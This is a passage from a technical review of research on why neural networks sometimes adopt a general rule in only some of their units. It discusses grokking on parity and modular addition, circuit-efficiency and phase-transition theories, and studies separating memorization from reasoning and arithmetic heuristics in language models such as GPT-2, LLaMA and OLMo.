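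Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their input weights and removed those with the smallest weights to find out which neurons were responsible. The *active subnetwork* is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that still gives the same answers as the whole network on a chosen set of inputs. This set was large before the jump in accuracy and shrank by orders of magnitude at the jump. At the end of training, it contained 6 neurons in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

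During training, the weights of these few neurons were on average about as large as those of other neurons until shortly before the jump. They then grew rapidly while the rest of the network's weights slowly shrank. The neurons most active during memorization had grown slightly before the jump, then faded. Most neurons ended up with weights close to zero. By the end of the transition, the small set alone reproduced the whole network's answers on new strings, while the answers of the remaining neurons matched them less and less.

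The sizes of 6 and 8 suggest what the neurons compute. Three positions can have eight combinations of values, and eight neurons can detect one combination each. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to compute the parity of three positions with six neurons. They did not show that the trained neurons use either construction. The smallest known solution needs only four neurons, but none of their networks learned it.

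They also caution that the large early subnetwork may not be purely memorizing. Their evidence comes from transformers trained on arithmetic. Before grokking, accuracy on division was near zero, but accuracy on addition matched the fraction of test sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped. This supports the explanation given earlier for the 19.9% in Manir and Rupa's experiment. It is only indirect evidence about parity, which involved a different network and task.

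These networks held both mechanisms for a while around the jump at most, whereas the spurious neurons in Qiu and colleagues' networks remained. The training set-up probably explains much of the difference. Merrill and colleagues used a loss that is exactly zero once an answer is right by a sufficient margin, so extra confidence did not reduce it further. Once the few parity neurons could classify all the training examples correctly on their own, the memorizing neurons no longer lowered the loss, and weight decay shrank them.

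In the final networks, fewer than 1% of the neurons followed the general mechanism, but those neurons determined every answer. Counting the neurons that follow each mechanism can therefore be a poor way to predict a network's behavior.

### What later work confirms

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) most directly confirms the 2024 result. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks of ten neurons on strings of 100 values, where the true rule is the parity of two positions and the cue is the value at a third. In a run with 10% conflict inputs, the weights on the cue grew quickly and those on the true rule stayed small. With a larger share of conflict inputs, several neurons learned the true rule around step 500. The neurons with large weights for the rule were exactly those with small weights for the cue. More conflict inputs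 produced more neurons that followed the rule, but the cue's influence never disappeared completely.

These simulations are illustrations without error bars. The accompanying proof covers the extreme case in which conflict inputs become vanishingly rare as the strings get longer. In that case, the network gets almost every conflict input wrong, even after seeing enough examples to have learned the rule without the cue. The proof does not cover the division of units between the shortcut and the rule.

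Other theoretical papers assume the division, so they are not further evidence for it. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) start with separate core and shortcut neurons and cite Qiu and colleagues in support. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) is motivated by sparse parity and gives the true feature its own term in the network's formula from the start.

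Some evidence for the shrinking subnetwork comes from another task. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses a standard physical model of magnetism, reports that a substantial fraction of neurons became inactive during grokking, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000. Grokking did not occur in a run where the number of active neurons stayed the same.

But a network can also compute parity with almost all of its neurons rather than a small subnetwork. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on the parity of three positions out of 20 and changed the learning rule to spread the computation more evenly over the neurons. Its measure of participation, which is close to 1 when nearly all neurons take part, rose from 0.15 to 0.96. With about 2,000 training examples, accuracy on new strings was 100% under both learning rules. With about 300, it was 100% under the original rule and 98.8%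 under the changed one. These networks learned without the delay seen in grokking, so they do not exactly repeat the 2023 experiment.

### Where the division breaks down

Spurious neurons are also less stable in some networks than in those of Qiu and colleagues. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studied image networks trained on colored digits, with color as the misleading cue. With a high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, neurons that responded more to color than to the digit did not reliably keep doing so. In one experiment, a neuron's use of the cue grew, then dropped after a single large update that was presumably caused by errors on conflict inputs. The learning rate there was 0.1, compared with 0.0001 in the Boolean experiments, but the tasks and networks differ too much to compare the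 two directly.

The same paper reports that 55.4% of neurons in one network responded more to the digit than to color, as did 85.9% in another network trained with a different learning rate. Such measurements of the share of units are rare. However, the method assigns every neuron to whichever feature it responds to more, so a neuron that responds almost equally to both still counts fully toward one.

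A more serious limit comes from modular addition. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on sums modulo 113 after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. A network can fit the wrong answers only by memorizing them, so memorization remains useful however well the network learns to add.

Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by strength, the largest contribution each could make to the output. The strongest neurons also tended to have output weights closest to a single wave, the pattern that networks use for modular addition. Liu and Lu then took the group from the top of the ranking that scored best on correct sums, and the smallest group from the bottom that still reproduced the wrong training answers. The two groups did not overlap in wide enough networks, so a researcher who stopped there might have reported a clean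 division.

The top-ranked group, however, was only somewhat better at addition than the whole network. When Liu and Lu instead kept all the neurons but removed everything except the strongest wave from each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums rose close to 100%, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The removed part mostly reproduced the memorized answers. Filtering only the top-ranked group worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the neurons outside that group must also have held part of the rule. Many neurons apparently contributed to both mechanisms, so sorting whole neurons cannot separate the two.

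The Boolean tasks make a clean division much easier to achieve and to see. The cue and the core feature depend on different positions, so a neuron can specialize in one by ignoring the positions of the other, and a researcher can sort the neurons by their weights. Each neuron is connected to every position, so the task does not force them to specialize, and their doing so is a finding about training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their data keep the two features completely separate, and that proving the two groups of neurons stay apart would be difficult.

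In modular addition, by contrast, the rule and the memorized answers depend on the same two numbers. Language is often more like modular addition in this respect. Qiu and colleagues point to two common text datasets, one of sentence pairs and one of online comments, in which the misleading cues are closely tied to the wording. For example, removing a negative word can change what a sentence means, so if that word is also a misleading cue, a neuron that detects it could serve both the heuristic and the general mechanism.

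## Why training can leave the general mechanism in only some units

Training lowers a loss, so a lasting mixture of mechanisms needs an explanation. Either the mixture has a lower loss than either mechanism alone, or something keeps training from reaching a better solution. Qiu and colleagues give the first kind of explanation for their networks, saying that the cue still makes them more confident on most examples. Three other accounts cover networks trained on data with no misleading cue. They describe different kinds of mixture, so more than one can be right.

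### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares memorization and the general mechanism by their efficiency. The paper calls a mechanism that turns inputs into logits a *circuit*, and a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Even after the network gets every training answer right, more confidence still lowers the loss. But more confidence requires larger logits, and weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. A more efficient circuit provides more confidence for the same penalty, so training should strengthen it and weaken the other.

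To work out how far this goes, they built a toy model. Both mechanisms are fixed tables of answers, and training changes only how strongly each one contributes:

- The logit for each possible answer is **w_G o_G + w_M o_M**. Here o_G is the output of the general mechanism, o_M is the output of memorization, and w_G and w_M are their strengths. On training examples, both tables give the right answer a 1 and all other answers a 0. On new examples, the general table still gives the 1 to the right answer, but the memorizing table gives it to a wrong one.
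- P_G and P_M are the overall sizes of the weights that each mechanism needs at strength 1. The more efficient mechanism has the smaller P.
- In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. To reach strength w, a mechanism's weights must therefore grow by a factor of w^(1/κ). This makes the weight-decay penalty proportional to **(w_G^(1/κ) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) P_M)²**.

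The two tables agree on all training examples, so the fit to the data depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. The way of dividing that sum that minimizes the rest of the loss depends on κ.

If κ is below 2, the penalty on a mechanism rises faster than its strength, and the first small contribution from either mechanism adds almost no penalty. The optimum therefore always contains both, in the ratio w_M / w_G = (P_G / P_M)^(2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is 2 or more, each further increase in a mechanism's strength adds no more penalty than the last. The optimum then puts all the strength into the more efficient mechanism, and the other one disappears.

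In the main simulation, κ was 1.2 and P_M was twice P_G. With these values, the formula makes memorization one-eighth as strong as the general mechanism at the optimum, or a ninth of the total strength. The network would still answer every new example correctly, because the right answer's logit would be eight times that of the memorized wrong answer. Test accuracy in this toy model is 100% whenever w_G is larger than w_M and 0% whenever it is smaller, so it shows which mechanism is stronger but not by how much. A score in between is possible only if the balance differs from one input to the next, as it presumably does in real networks.

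Varma and colleagues say that their theory does not settle which of the two cases applies to real networks. If κ were literally the number of layers, every network with two or more layers would end up with a single mechanism, but they treat κ as an adjustable number. They ran experiments to find out which case occurs.

### The critical dataset size

Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each additional example requires a further change to the weights, whereas a network that can already add gets the new example right without any change. Memorization should therefore be more efficient on very small datasets, and the general mechanism more efficient on large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

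They checked this on sums modulo 113 by training small transformers that contained only one of the two mechanisms. They trained some networks on random answers, which forced them to memorize. To get the general mechanism, they trained others on large datasets and kept only those in which the waves described by Nanda and colleagues made up more than 95% of the logits. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, and the general networks did not. However, the weight size needed varied considerably between random starts for both kinds of network, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the general ones.

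The researchers used the theory to predict two new effects. The first is *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks had learned to add, then continued training them on only some of those sums. When the remaining set was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero, although the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. The drop occurred at nearly the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The theory implies this too, because stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both mechanisms by the same factor. Test accuracy dropped similarly on many of the other arithmetic and algebraic tasks they tried.

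The second effect, *semi-grokking*, is a late rise in test accuracy that stops partway. It should occur near the critical dataset size, where the two mechanisms are about equally efficient, but only if the training optimum is a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues expected it to be rare, because accuracy changes steeply with the balance between the mechanisms, so they trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, including the one they show in detail, which reached 83%.

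Varma and colleagues are cautious about concluding that these networks hold a stable mixture, because many other runs stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs, or passes through the training data, and then reached 100%. In a run with 1,532 sums, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. It then rose to 100% just as the total size of the weights suddenly dropped. They guess that training had first found an inferior version of the general mechanism, no more efficient than memorization, and later found a better one. An accuracy of 83% may therefore reflect a poor general mechanism rather than a lasting balance between memorization and the best available one. They also expect that many of the runs that ended at intermediate accuracy would have reached 100% with more training.

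Semi-grokking also does not show that the two mechanisms occupy separate units. The theory concerns what share each mechanism contributes, and Varma and colleagues did not ablate neurons to see where each one was. Later work by Liu and Lu on the same kind of task suggests that many neurons contribute to both.

Varma and colleagues estimated the two contributions by splitting the logits into the waves of the general mechanism and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. In networks that had first learned all the sums and then continued training on fewer, the ratio between the two parts rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as the size of the remaining dataset increased. Test accuracy can reflect changes in only a small part of that range, since it is close to 0% or 100% at either end. The estimate is rough and tends to overstate the general mechanism, because some of what memorization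 contributes on training examples also looks like waves.

The account depends on weight decay, but grokking sometimes occurs without it, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient mechanisms, though more weakly. They regard their theory as one part of the explanation.

### Why only some units change

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) directly address the share of units that learn a rule. Using a model from the physics of condensation, they argue that these units behave like water vapor under compression. As the vapor is compressed, its pressure rises until droplets begin to form. Condensation then lowers the pressure, so the vapor cannot all condense at once, and droplets and vapor coexist over a range of volumes. In the network, the remaining error plays the role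 of the pressure.

In their first example, the right answer depends on a single direction w* in the space of inputs. If z = w*·x is the position of input x along that direction, the target is

**y = z + ε(z³ − 3z)**

with ε = −0.3 in the main experiment. A two-layer network has to learn this from examples. The *overlap* of a unit is w·w*, the product of its input weights with the target direction. It is 0 if the unit ignores that direction and close to 1 or −1 if the unit has specialized in it. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter, because its value shows which phase a system is in.

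Training in this model adds random noise to every update and continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. In the limit of very large networks, each unit's weights are then an independent draw from the same distribution, which Rubin and colleagues can calculate. It has three phases:

1. With much noise or little data, all overlaps scatter around 0.
2. In the mixed phase, some units have overlaps around 0 and others have overlaps near 1 or −1.
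3. With little noise or much data, practically all units have specialized.

In the mixed phase, a histogram of the overlaps has several separate peaks, so fitting a mixture of bell curves to them can estimate the share of units in each peak.

The reason why some units stay behind is easiest to follow in their second example, modular addition. Here the order parameter is the strength r with which a unit responds to the two inputs at a given frequency. A unit is more likely to have a value of r if the following cost is lower:

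**r² − u a² r⁴ + c r⁶**

The first term is weight decay, which favors r = 0. The last is a small extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues added to keep r from growing without limit. The middle term is the benefit of reducing the network's error. In it, a is the error that remains, from 1 if the network has learned nothing to 0 if it is perfect, and u is a number that rises as the noise falls. The mixed phase then comes about as follows:

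- At high noise, u is small and the cost is lowest at r = 0, so no units respond to the frequency.
- As the noise falls, u rises and a second low point appears at a larger r. Once it is about as low as the first, some units move there.
- These units reduce the error a. That shrinks the benefit term for every other unit, since the term contains a².
- If all units moved at once, the error would drop so far that r = 0 would again have the lower cost. Only as many units move as will keep the two low points level.
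- A further fall in the noise raises u again and makes room for more units, until almost none remain at r = 0.

A unit that has not specialized is therefore the same kind of unit as one that has. It had the same chance to specialize, but the others had already removed part of the error that would have driven it to do so.

### Reading the fraction off the error

Rubin and colleagues solved these equations numerically for a network with 1,000 units and a modulus of 401. The mixed phase began at a noise level of 0.227 and ended at 0.175. Over that range, the fraction of units that had specialized went from almost none to almost all, while the error fell only from 1 to 0.7. By the end of the phase, the percentage reduction in error was therefore far lower than the percentage of units that followed the rule.

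The error does depend on the fraction, but on other things as well. If p is the fraction, σ² the noise level and s a constant that reflects the typical size of the output weights, the relation is

**a = σ² / (σ² + s p r⁴)**

Many weakly responding units can produce the same error as a few strongly responding ones, and the error also changes with the noise. An evaluator would need r, s and σ² to calculate p, but no behavioral test measures r, which is a property of the units.

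Accuracy would be misleading in the opposite direction. In this calculation, the network's average output equals the target multiplied by 1 − a, so the right answer has the highest average output as soon as a is slightly below 1, when hardly any units have specialized. Someone who looked only at which answer had the highest output might conclude that the whole network had learned to add.

The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for such comparisons. It assumes that the network trains on every possible sum, leaving no sums for a separate test set. It also treats a unit's response to each frequency as independent of its responses to the others, so the fraction refers to one frequency at a time, whereas the neurons that Zhong and colleagues traced mostly served just one frequency.

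### Evidence from 200 networks

For the first example, with the target direction w*, Rubin and colleagues compared the theory with 200 trained networks, at least four on each of 50 random datasets. In the standard version, each network had 700 units and learned from 3,000 examples, each with 150 input numbers. They varied the noise and repeated the experiment with smaller and larger versions of the whole setup.

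At high noise, the overlaps formed a single peak around 0, and the networks learned little of the cubic part of the target. Below a noise level of about 0.18, they began to learn it, and groups of units with overlaps near 1 and −1 also appeared. In larger networks, the change was sharper and the measured distributions were closer to the calculated ones.

To get enough data, the team combined the units of all 200 networks in one distribution. Several peaks in that distribution could come from a mix of networks in which every unit had specialized and networks in which none had. The theory makes this unlikely because it treats every unit in every network as a separate draw, and its good fit to the data supports it. But the published curves do not show the split inside any single network.

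Another experiment trained networks of different widths on 600 examples. With 2,800 units, the distribution of overlaps had one peak. Specialized groups appeared at 1,400 units and became more pronounced at 700, where the test loss also showed the late drop typical of grokking. This fits the theory, in which the benefit of specializing is divided among all units. A wider network can therefore have a smaller share of specialized units after training on the same data.

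The mixed phase also does not meet the earlier definition of partial adoption, because the units that remain at zero ignore the target feature rather than follow a rival rule. In the modular-addition calculation, a network reduced to these units would produce almost no useful output, let alone a heuristic's answers. The first example comes a little closer to partial adoption. Small random overlaps are enough for the units together to fit much of the linear part of the target, so the unspecialized units might crudely approximate the rule, but Rubin and colleagues did not test this by ablating the specialized units.

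### Why strong units specialize first

Rubin and colleagues treat all units as interchangeable. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study a case in which some units matter more than others, and find that the more important units need less data to specialize than the others.

In their set-up, one network, the teacher, produces the right answers, and a second network with the same layout, the student, has to learn from them. With one hidden layer of k units and d input numbers, the target is

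**f(x) = (1/√k) · (v₁φ(w₁·x/√d) + … + vₖφ(wₖ·x/√d))**

The general rule has many parts, one for each teacher unit, and the output weight vᵢ determines how much part i affects the answer. A student unit has specialized if its input weights overlap with those of a particular teacher unit.

The student never sees the parts separately. Each training answer contains vᵢ times the output of unit i, but also the outputs of all other units and some random noise. A unit with a large output weight stands out more clearly from this background. Barbier and colleagues show that learning one of its input weights w is equivalent to estimating it from a noisy reading of the form

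**√q · w + noise**

where q is the signal-to-noise ratio. In their equations, q rises with the amount of data and with v². It also rises with the overlap that the student has already reached, and it is zero when the overlap is zero. A group of units can therefore remain unspecialized as data accumulate and then specialize abruptly once the data pass a threshold, which is lower for larger output weights.

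One of their examples has four equally common output weights, ±1/√5 and ±3/√5. The squares are 0.2 and 1.8, so the signal from the strong half of the units is nine times as large for the same amount of data. With one common choice of φ, the weak half specialized only when the number of training examples reached about 5d². This second transition reduced the error much less than the first, when the strong half specialized. Between the two transitions, only half of the student's units have specialized, but they hold 90% of the total squared output weight, so a test score will mostly reflect them.

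If all output weights are equal, all units specialize together. If the weights follow a bell curve, units specialize one after another as the data increase, from the largest output weights to the smallest, rather than in a single second step. At any realistic amount of data, some units with small output weights will remain unspecialized.

Before any unit has specialized, the student can still learn a linear approximation of the target and, for some choices of φ, a quadratic one. This approximation is the closest thing to a heuristic in this setting, but all the units together produce it, not a separate group of them.

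These results rest on strong assumptions. The student has the same layout as the teacher and is given the distributions of the teacher's weights and the noise. It also uses the data optimally, by sampling from all possible weights in proportion to how well they explain the answers. The number of units grows in proportion to d and the number of examples in proportion to d². The theory describes only the end result, not the course of training.

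The experiments that confirmed the order of specialization started the student at the teacher's weights. They show that partly specialized networks exist where the theory predicts, but not that ordinary training would reach them. In other experiments, the student started from random weights. When the output weights had only one or a few possible values, training quickly reached the approximate solution and then stalled, and the number of updates needed to get past it grew exponentially with d. Results for output weights drawn from a bell curve were inconclusive.

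### More data or longer training

If a network has only partly adopted a general mechanism, a developer might try to complete the process with more data or training. The three accounts predict different results.

| Account | More data | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Memorization weakens. It disappears if κ is 2 or more and only shrinks if κ is below 2. | No change at the optimum, but training may first have to find an efficient general mechanism. |
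| Rubin and colleagues | More units specialize, until practically all have. | No change once the distribution of weights has settled. |
| Barbier and colleagues | Units with smaller and smaller output weights specialize. | Not part of the theory. In some experiments, the time needed grew exponentially with d. |

All three accounts agree that more data should help. The effect of longer training depends on whether the network has already reached the best solution available to it, and some evidence suggests that partly general networks often have not. Varma and colleagues compared networks that started from random weights with networks that had already learned to add and then continued training on the same reduced data. The networks that had already learned to add always ended with a lower training loss. They needed only 800 to 1,000 sums to keep an accuracy of about 70%, while a network that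 started from random weights reached that level with about 2,000. The mixture therefore depended on the starting weights as well as the data.

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that such delays occur because a partly trained network can sit in a metastable state, a low point of the loss separated by a barrier from the lowest one. Ordinary training computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise eventually pushes the network over the barrier. The waiting time should then grow exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. A partial state would therefore end with enough training, and much sooner with smaller batches or a higher learning rate.

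The experimenters tested this on linear networks with 170 weights and two features to learn. From random weights, a network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When it started in a state that contained only one of the features, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. As the experimenters varied the learning rate, the waiting times closely followed the predicted line. But they had deliberately started these networks in the partial state, and the network that started from random weights avoided it. The result therefore shows how a network could leave a partial state, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads into one.

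Ersoy and Wiesner also point out that researchers disagree about the physics behind the mixed phase. Rubin and colleagues' comparison with condensation implies a barrier between the two phases, but in a later study of grokking, Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier. If there is no barrier, a network moving slowly toward the general rule could look like a stable mixture for a long time.

More training may also not help if there is too little data. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on a target that depends on a few directions in the input. The network learns some of these directions within the first few steps, but those steps reveal nothing about the others, which makes them hard to learn. Montanari and Wang predict that gradient descent will not learn the hard directions unless the number of training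 examples per input dimension is above a threshold, which they calculate. With more data than that, the network learns them after a delay, which gets longer the closer the data are to the threshold.

For a single neuron learning the square of the input's position along one direction, the calculated threshold is about 6 examples for each number in the input, while the best known methods need only 0.5. Simulations agreed well with the prediction. The proof covers the shape of the loss around the network early in training. Its link to what the network learns much later is still a hypothesis.

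If this is right, two networks could have the same intermediate score, yet one would need only more training time to improve, while the other would not improve until someone added data. A developer could not tell which network they had from the score or from a long plateau in the training record.

Even the agreement about data may not apply to heuristics. A network must store more to memorize each new example, but a cue that is right nine times out of ten works as well on a million examples as on a thousand, and only its exceptions add to what the network must store. Larger datasets should therefore push a network to learn the general rule, as they do in the other accounts, but not to drop the cue. This is consistent with the networks of Qiu and colleagues, which kept their spurious neurons despite a constant supply of new examples. For such a heuristic, the proportion of conflict inputs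 in the training data probably matters more than the amount of data.

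## Separate and shared mechanisms in language models

The clean divisions described so far come from small networks that learned a single task from random weights. Language models have usually learned a great deal from general text before anyone trains them on a particular task, so a heuristic and a general mechanism can both draw on existing features. They also have many layers, so one mechanism can use another's output as input. Either difference could lead the two mechanisms to share units.

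### Separating memorization from reasoning

In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim of separate units. They trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a newer model with 3 billion weights, on two tasks that allow both memorized and generalized answers.

In the first task, the model adds four numbers. During training, whenever a sum ended in one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497, the target was a fixed code instead of the total. A special pair after two new numbers is therefore a conflict input. In the second task, the model reads that Rose and Vicky are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, then has to infer Vicky's color. The training data linked Vicky to other colors, so this question is also a conflict input. The team deliberately chose models that gave both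 kinds of answer. When they stopped training GPT-2 on addition, it gave the code on 62% of test prompts and the sum on 38%.

They then looked for almost identical prompts that got different kinds of answer, such as the same sum with its first two numbers swapped. They used these to compare each neuron's average activity for memorized and general answers. They took the 5% or 10% of neurons most strongly associated with the difference and shifted those neurons' activity toward the other kind of answer. As a control, they applied the same shifts to randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

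| | Memorized to general, chosen neurons | Memorized to general, random neurons | General to memorized, chosen neurons | General to memorized, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, inference | 83.7 | 8.4 | 35.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3 | 6.3 | 67.6 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.2, inference | 65.9 | 73.2 | 50.9 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, addition | 92.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

In GPT-2, the chosen neurons clearly matter. The results for LLaMA are harder to interpret. On the inference task, random shifts turned more memorized answers into general ones than the targeted shifts did. On addition, random shifts broke the model, which then gave neither memorized nor general answers.

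Huang and colleagues also conclude that memorization is much more fragile than generalization. They write that only 8.4% of GPT-2's memorized answers on the inference task were stable under random shifts. But in their table, 8.4% is the share that switched to the general answer, and 86.8% stayed memorized.

Even the GPT-2 result does not show that the two behaviors use separate units. The method selects one group of neurons whose activity differs between the behaviors, then shifts that group's activity either way. Such a group could work as a switch between two mechanisms that share most of their other units. The paper also uses "neurons" to mean values in each layer's output, which can combine contributions from many attention heads and neurons. Researchers could test for separation by ablating the units associated with one behavior and checking whether the other behavior survives.

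The chosen neurons do not seem to be general-purpose memorization neurons either. Neurons found on addition changed 65.9% of memorized answers to general ones on the inference task, but neurons found on the inference task changed only 15.4% on addition.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, came closer to such a test by removing memorized text from a model. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. The loss on a single memorized passage rises very sharply in some directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over a large sample of text looks almost flat along each of them. The average loss remains curved along directions that many inputs share.

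The team split each weight matrix into components to find the flat directions. Each component links a pattern *j* in the activity entering the layer to a pattern *i* in how the loss responds to the layer's output. The component's estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ and λᵢ measure the average strength of patterns *j* and *i*. The team removed the lowest-curvature components from three late layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, keeping 60% of the total curvature.

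After the edit, the model's rate of completing a set of memorized training passages word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a set of famous quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of their original values on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, but only 74% to 86% on questions that required remembered facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

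Merullo and colleagues made the same edit to an image classifier and revealed a general mechanism that memorization had been hiding. They had trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, so it had to memorize those labels. Before the edit, it gave the true label for 10.5% of the mislabeled images. Afterward, that figure was 66.5%, and accuracy on new images had risen from 67.0% to 71.7%.

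This is good evidence for two mechanisms, but again not for two sets of units, because each component is a matrix as large as the original and generally involves many neurons. Similarly, Liu and Lu recovered modular addition by filtering the weights of all neurons, after sorting whole neurons had failed. The team also did not check whether the removed components could recite text on their own.

Low curvature does not necessarily mean memorization. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorized such sums, or it may calculate them with specialized directions that few other inputs use. Similarly, the edited model's accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

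### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Work on individual neurons supports the idea that arithmetic depends on many specialized parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. To rank these neurons, they replaced each one's activity with its value on another prompt and measured the change in the answer's probability. The top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

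Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each adds a little to the right answer's logit, and together they usually make it the highest.

Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that fit each pattern on a list. If the overlap was above 60%, they counted the neuron as following that heuristic. The program classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator. The team had already selected these neurons as important, and the classified ones make up little more than 1% of all neurons in their layers. The team based its list of patterns on its own inspection of the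 neurons, so another team might have drawn the categories differently.

Two ablation tests support the classification. Setting all neurons of one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit its pattern, and had less effect on other prompts. The model still solved many of the matching prompts because each prompt fits several patterns. In the second test, the team ablated the neurons whose patterns fit a particular prompt. This did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit.

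Prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons together added slightly less to the right answer's logit. The mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of suitable heuristics, and, as in the parity networks, the number of neurons is a poor guide to the answer.

The team also looked for a competing mechanism in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from many points in training. They tested versions from step 23,000, the earliest they studied that was good at arithmetic, to the final version at step 143,000. In every version, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. All the important neurons appear to follow partial rules, and the team found no sign of a separate general mechanism, so this is not partial adoption.

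It is less clear whether those rules together form a general mechanism. A neuron for results between 150 and 159 and a neuron for results ending in 8 each follow a heuristic, but together they single out 158. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition similarly, with each neuron favoring a group of candidate answers and the correct answer belonging to every group.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that such neurons belong to a more orderly procedure that handles hundreds, tens and units separately. They found groups of neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one position, then replaced a group's activity with its activity on another sum. For example, the model's answer to 347 + 231 should change from 578 to 573 when the units group's activity is replaced with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773. In Llama 3 8B, these replacements produced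 exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

The heuristics often matched these groups. A neuron that responded to even results was in the units group, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues therefore suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of the digit-by-digit procedure. They based this on a visual check of the 20 highest-ranked neurons per group and layer, and call it preliminary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for the units and tens digits of a sum, and treats both kinds as parts of one addition mechanism.

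However, the digit groups are not a complete method of addition, because they do not seem to handle carrying. The main experiments used only sums without carries. In a further test, the team gave the model 347 + 231 but replaced its units activity with that from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. Column addition would carry the 1 to the tens and give 582, but the replacement mostly raised the probability of 572. Unless another part of the model supplies the carry, the digit groups would be right on sums without carries and wrong on many others, which would make them a heuristic on a larger scale.

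*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that training data may explain this. A small transformer trained on multiplication did develop an explicit representation of the carry when its answers had a space before each digit. The paper notes that the findings about large models concern networks whose training data never required them to learn systematic carrying.

The two arithmetic studies also show that the share of neurons found to be involved depends heavily on the method. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the digit groups included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, whereas Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of the model's performance with only about 1.5%. The first figure includes neurons that are sensitive to a digit, and the second only those that strongly affect the answer.

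A model that scores differently on two tests may still use the same neurons for both. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same calculations written as plain sums, Python code and word problems. When Llama-3-8B solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of about 50 neurons per layer from the successful run to the failed one. These neurons were important in all three formats. Copying their activity corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction when the failed run was a plain sum. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

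Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these errors come from differences in the activity of shared neurons. The result fits that view, but the successful run had the same numbers and so the same answer. The copied activity may just have transferred that answer to the failed run, in which case the result is weak evidence about why the failed run went wrong.

### When one mechanism builds on another

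Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) directly tested in *The Heuristic Core* whether a heuristic and a general mechanism occupy separate units in a language model. They trained BERT on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. Their conflict inputs came from HANS, the test set introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In these inputs, the second sentence repeats words from the first but does not follow from it.

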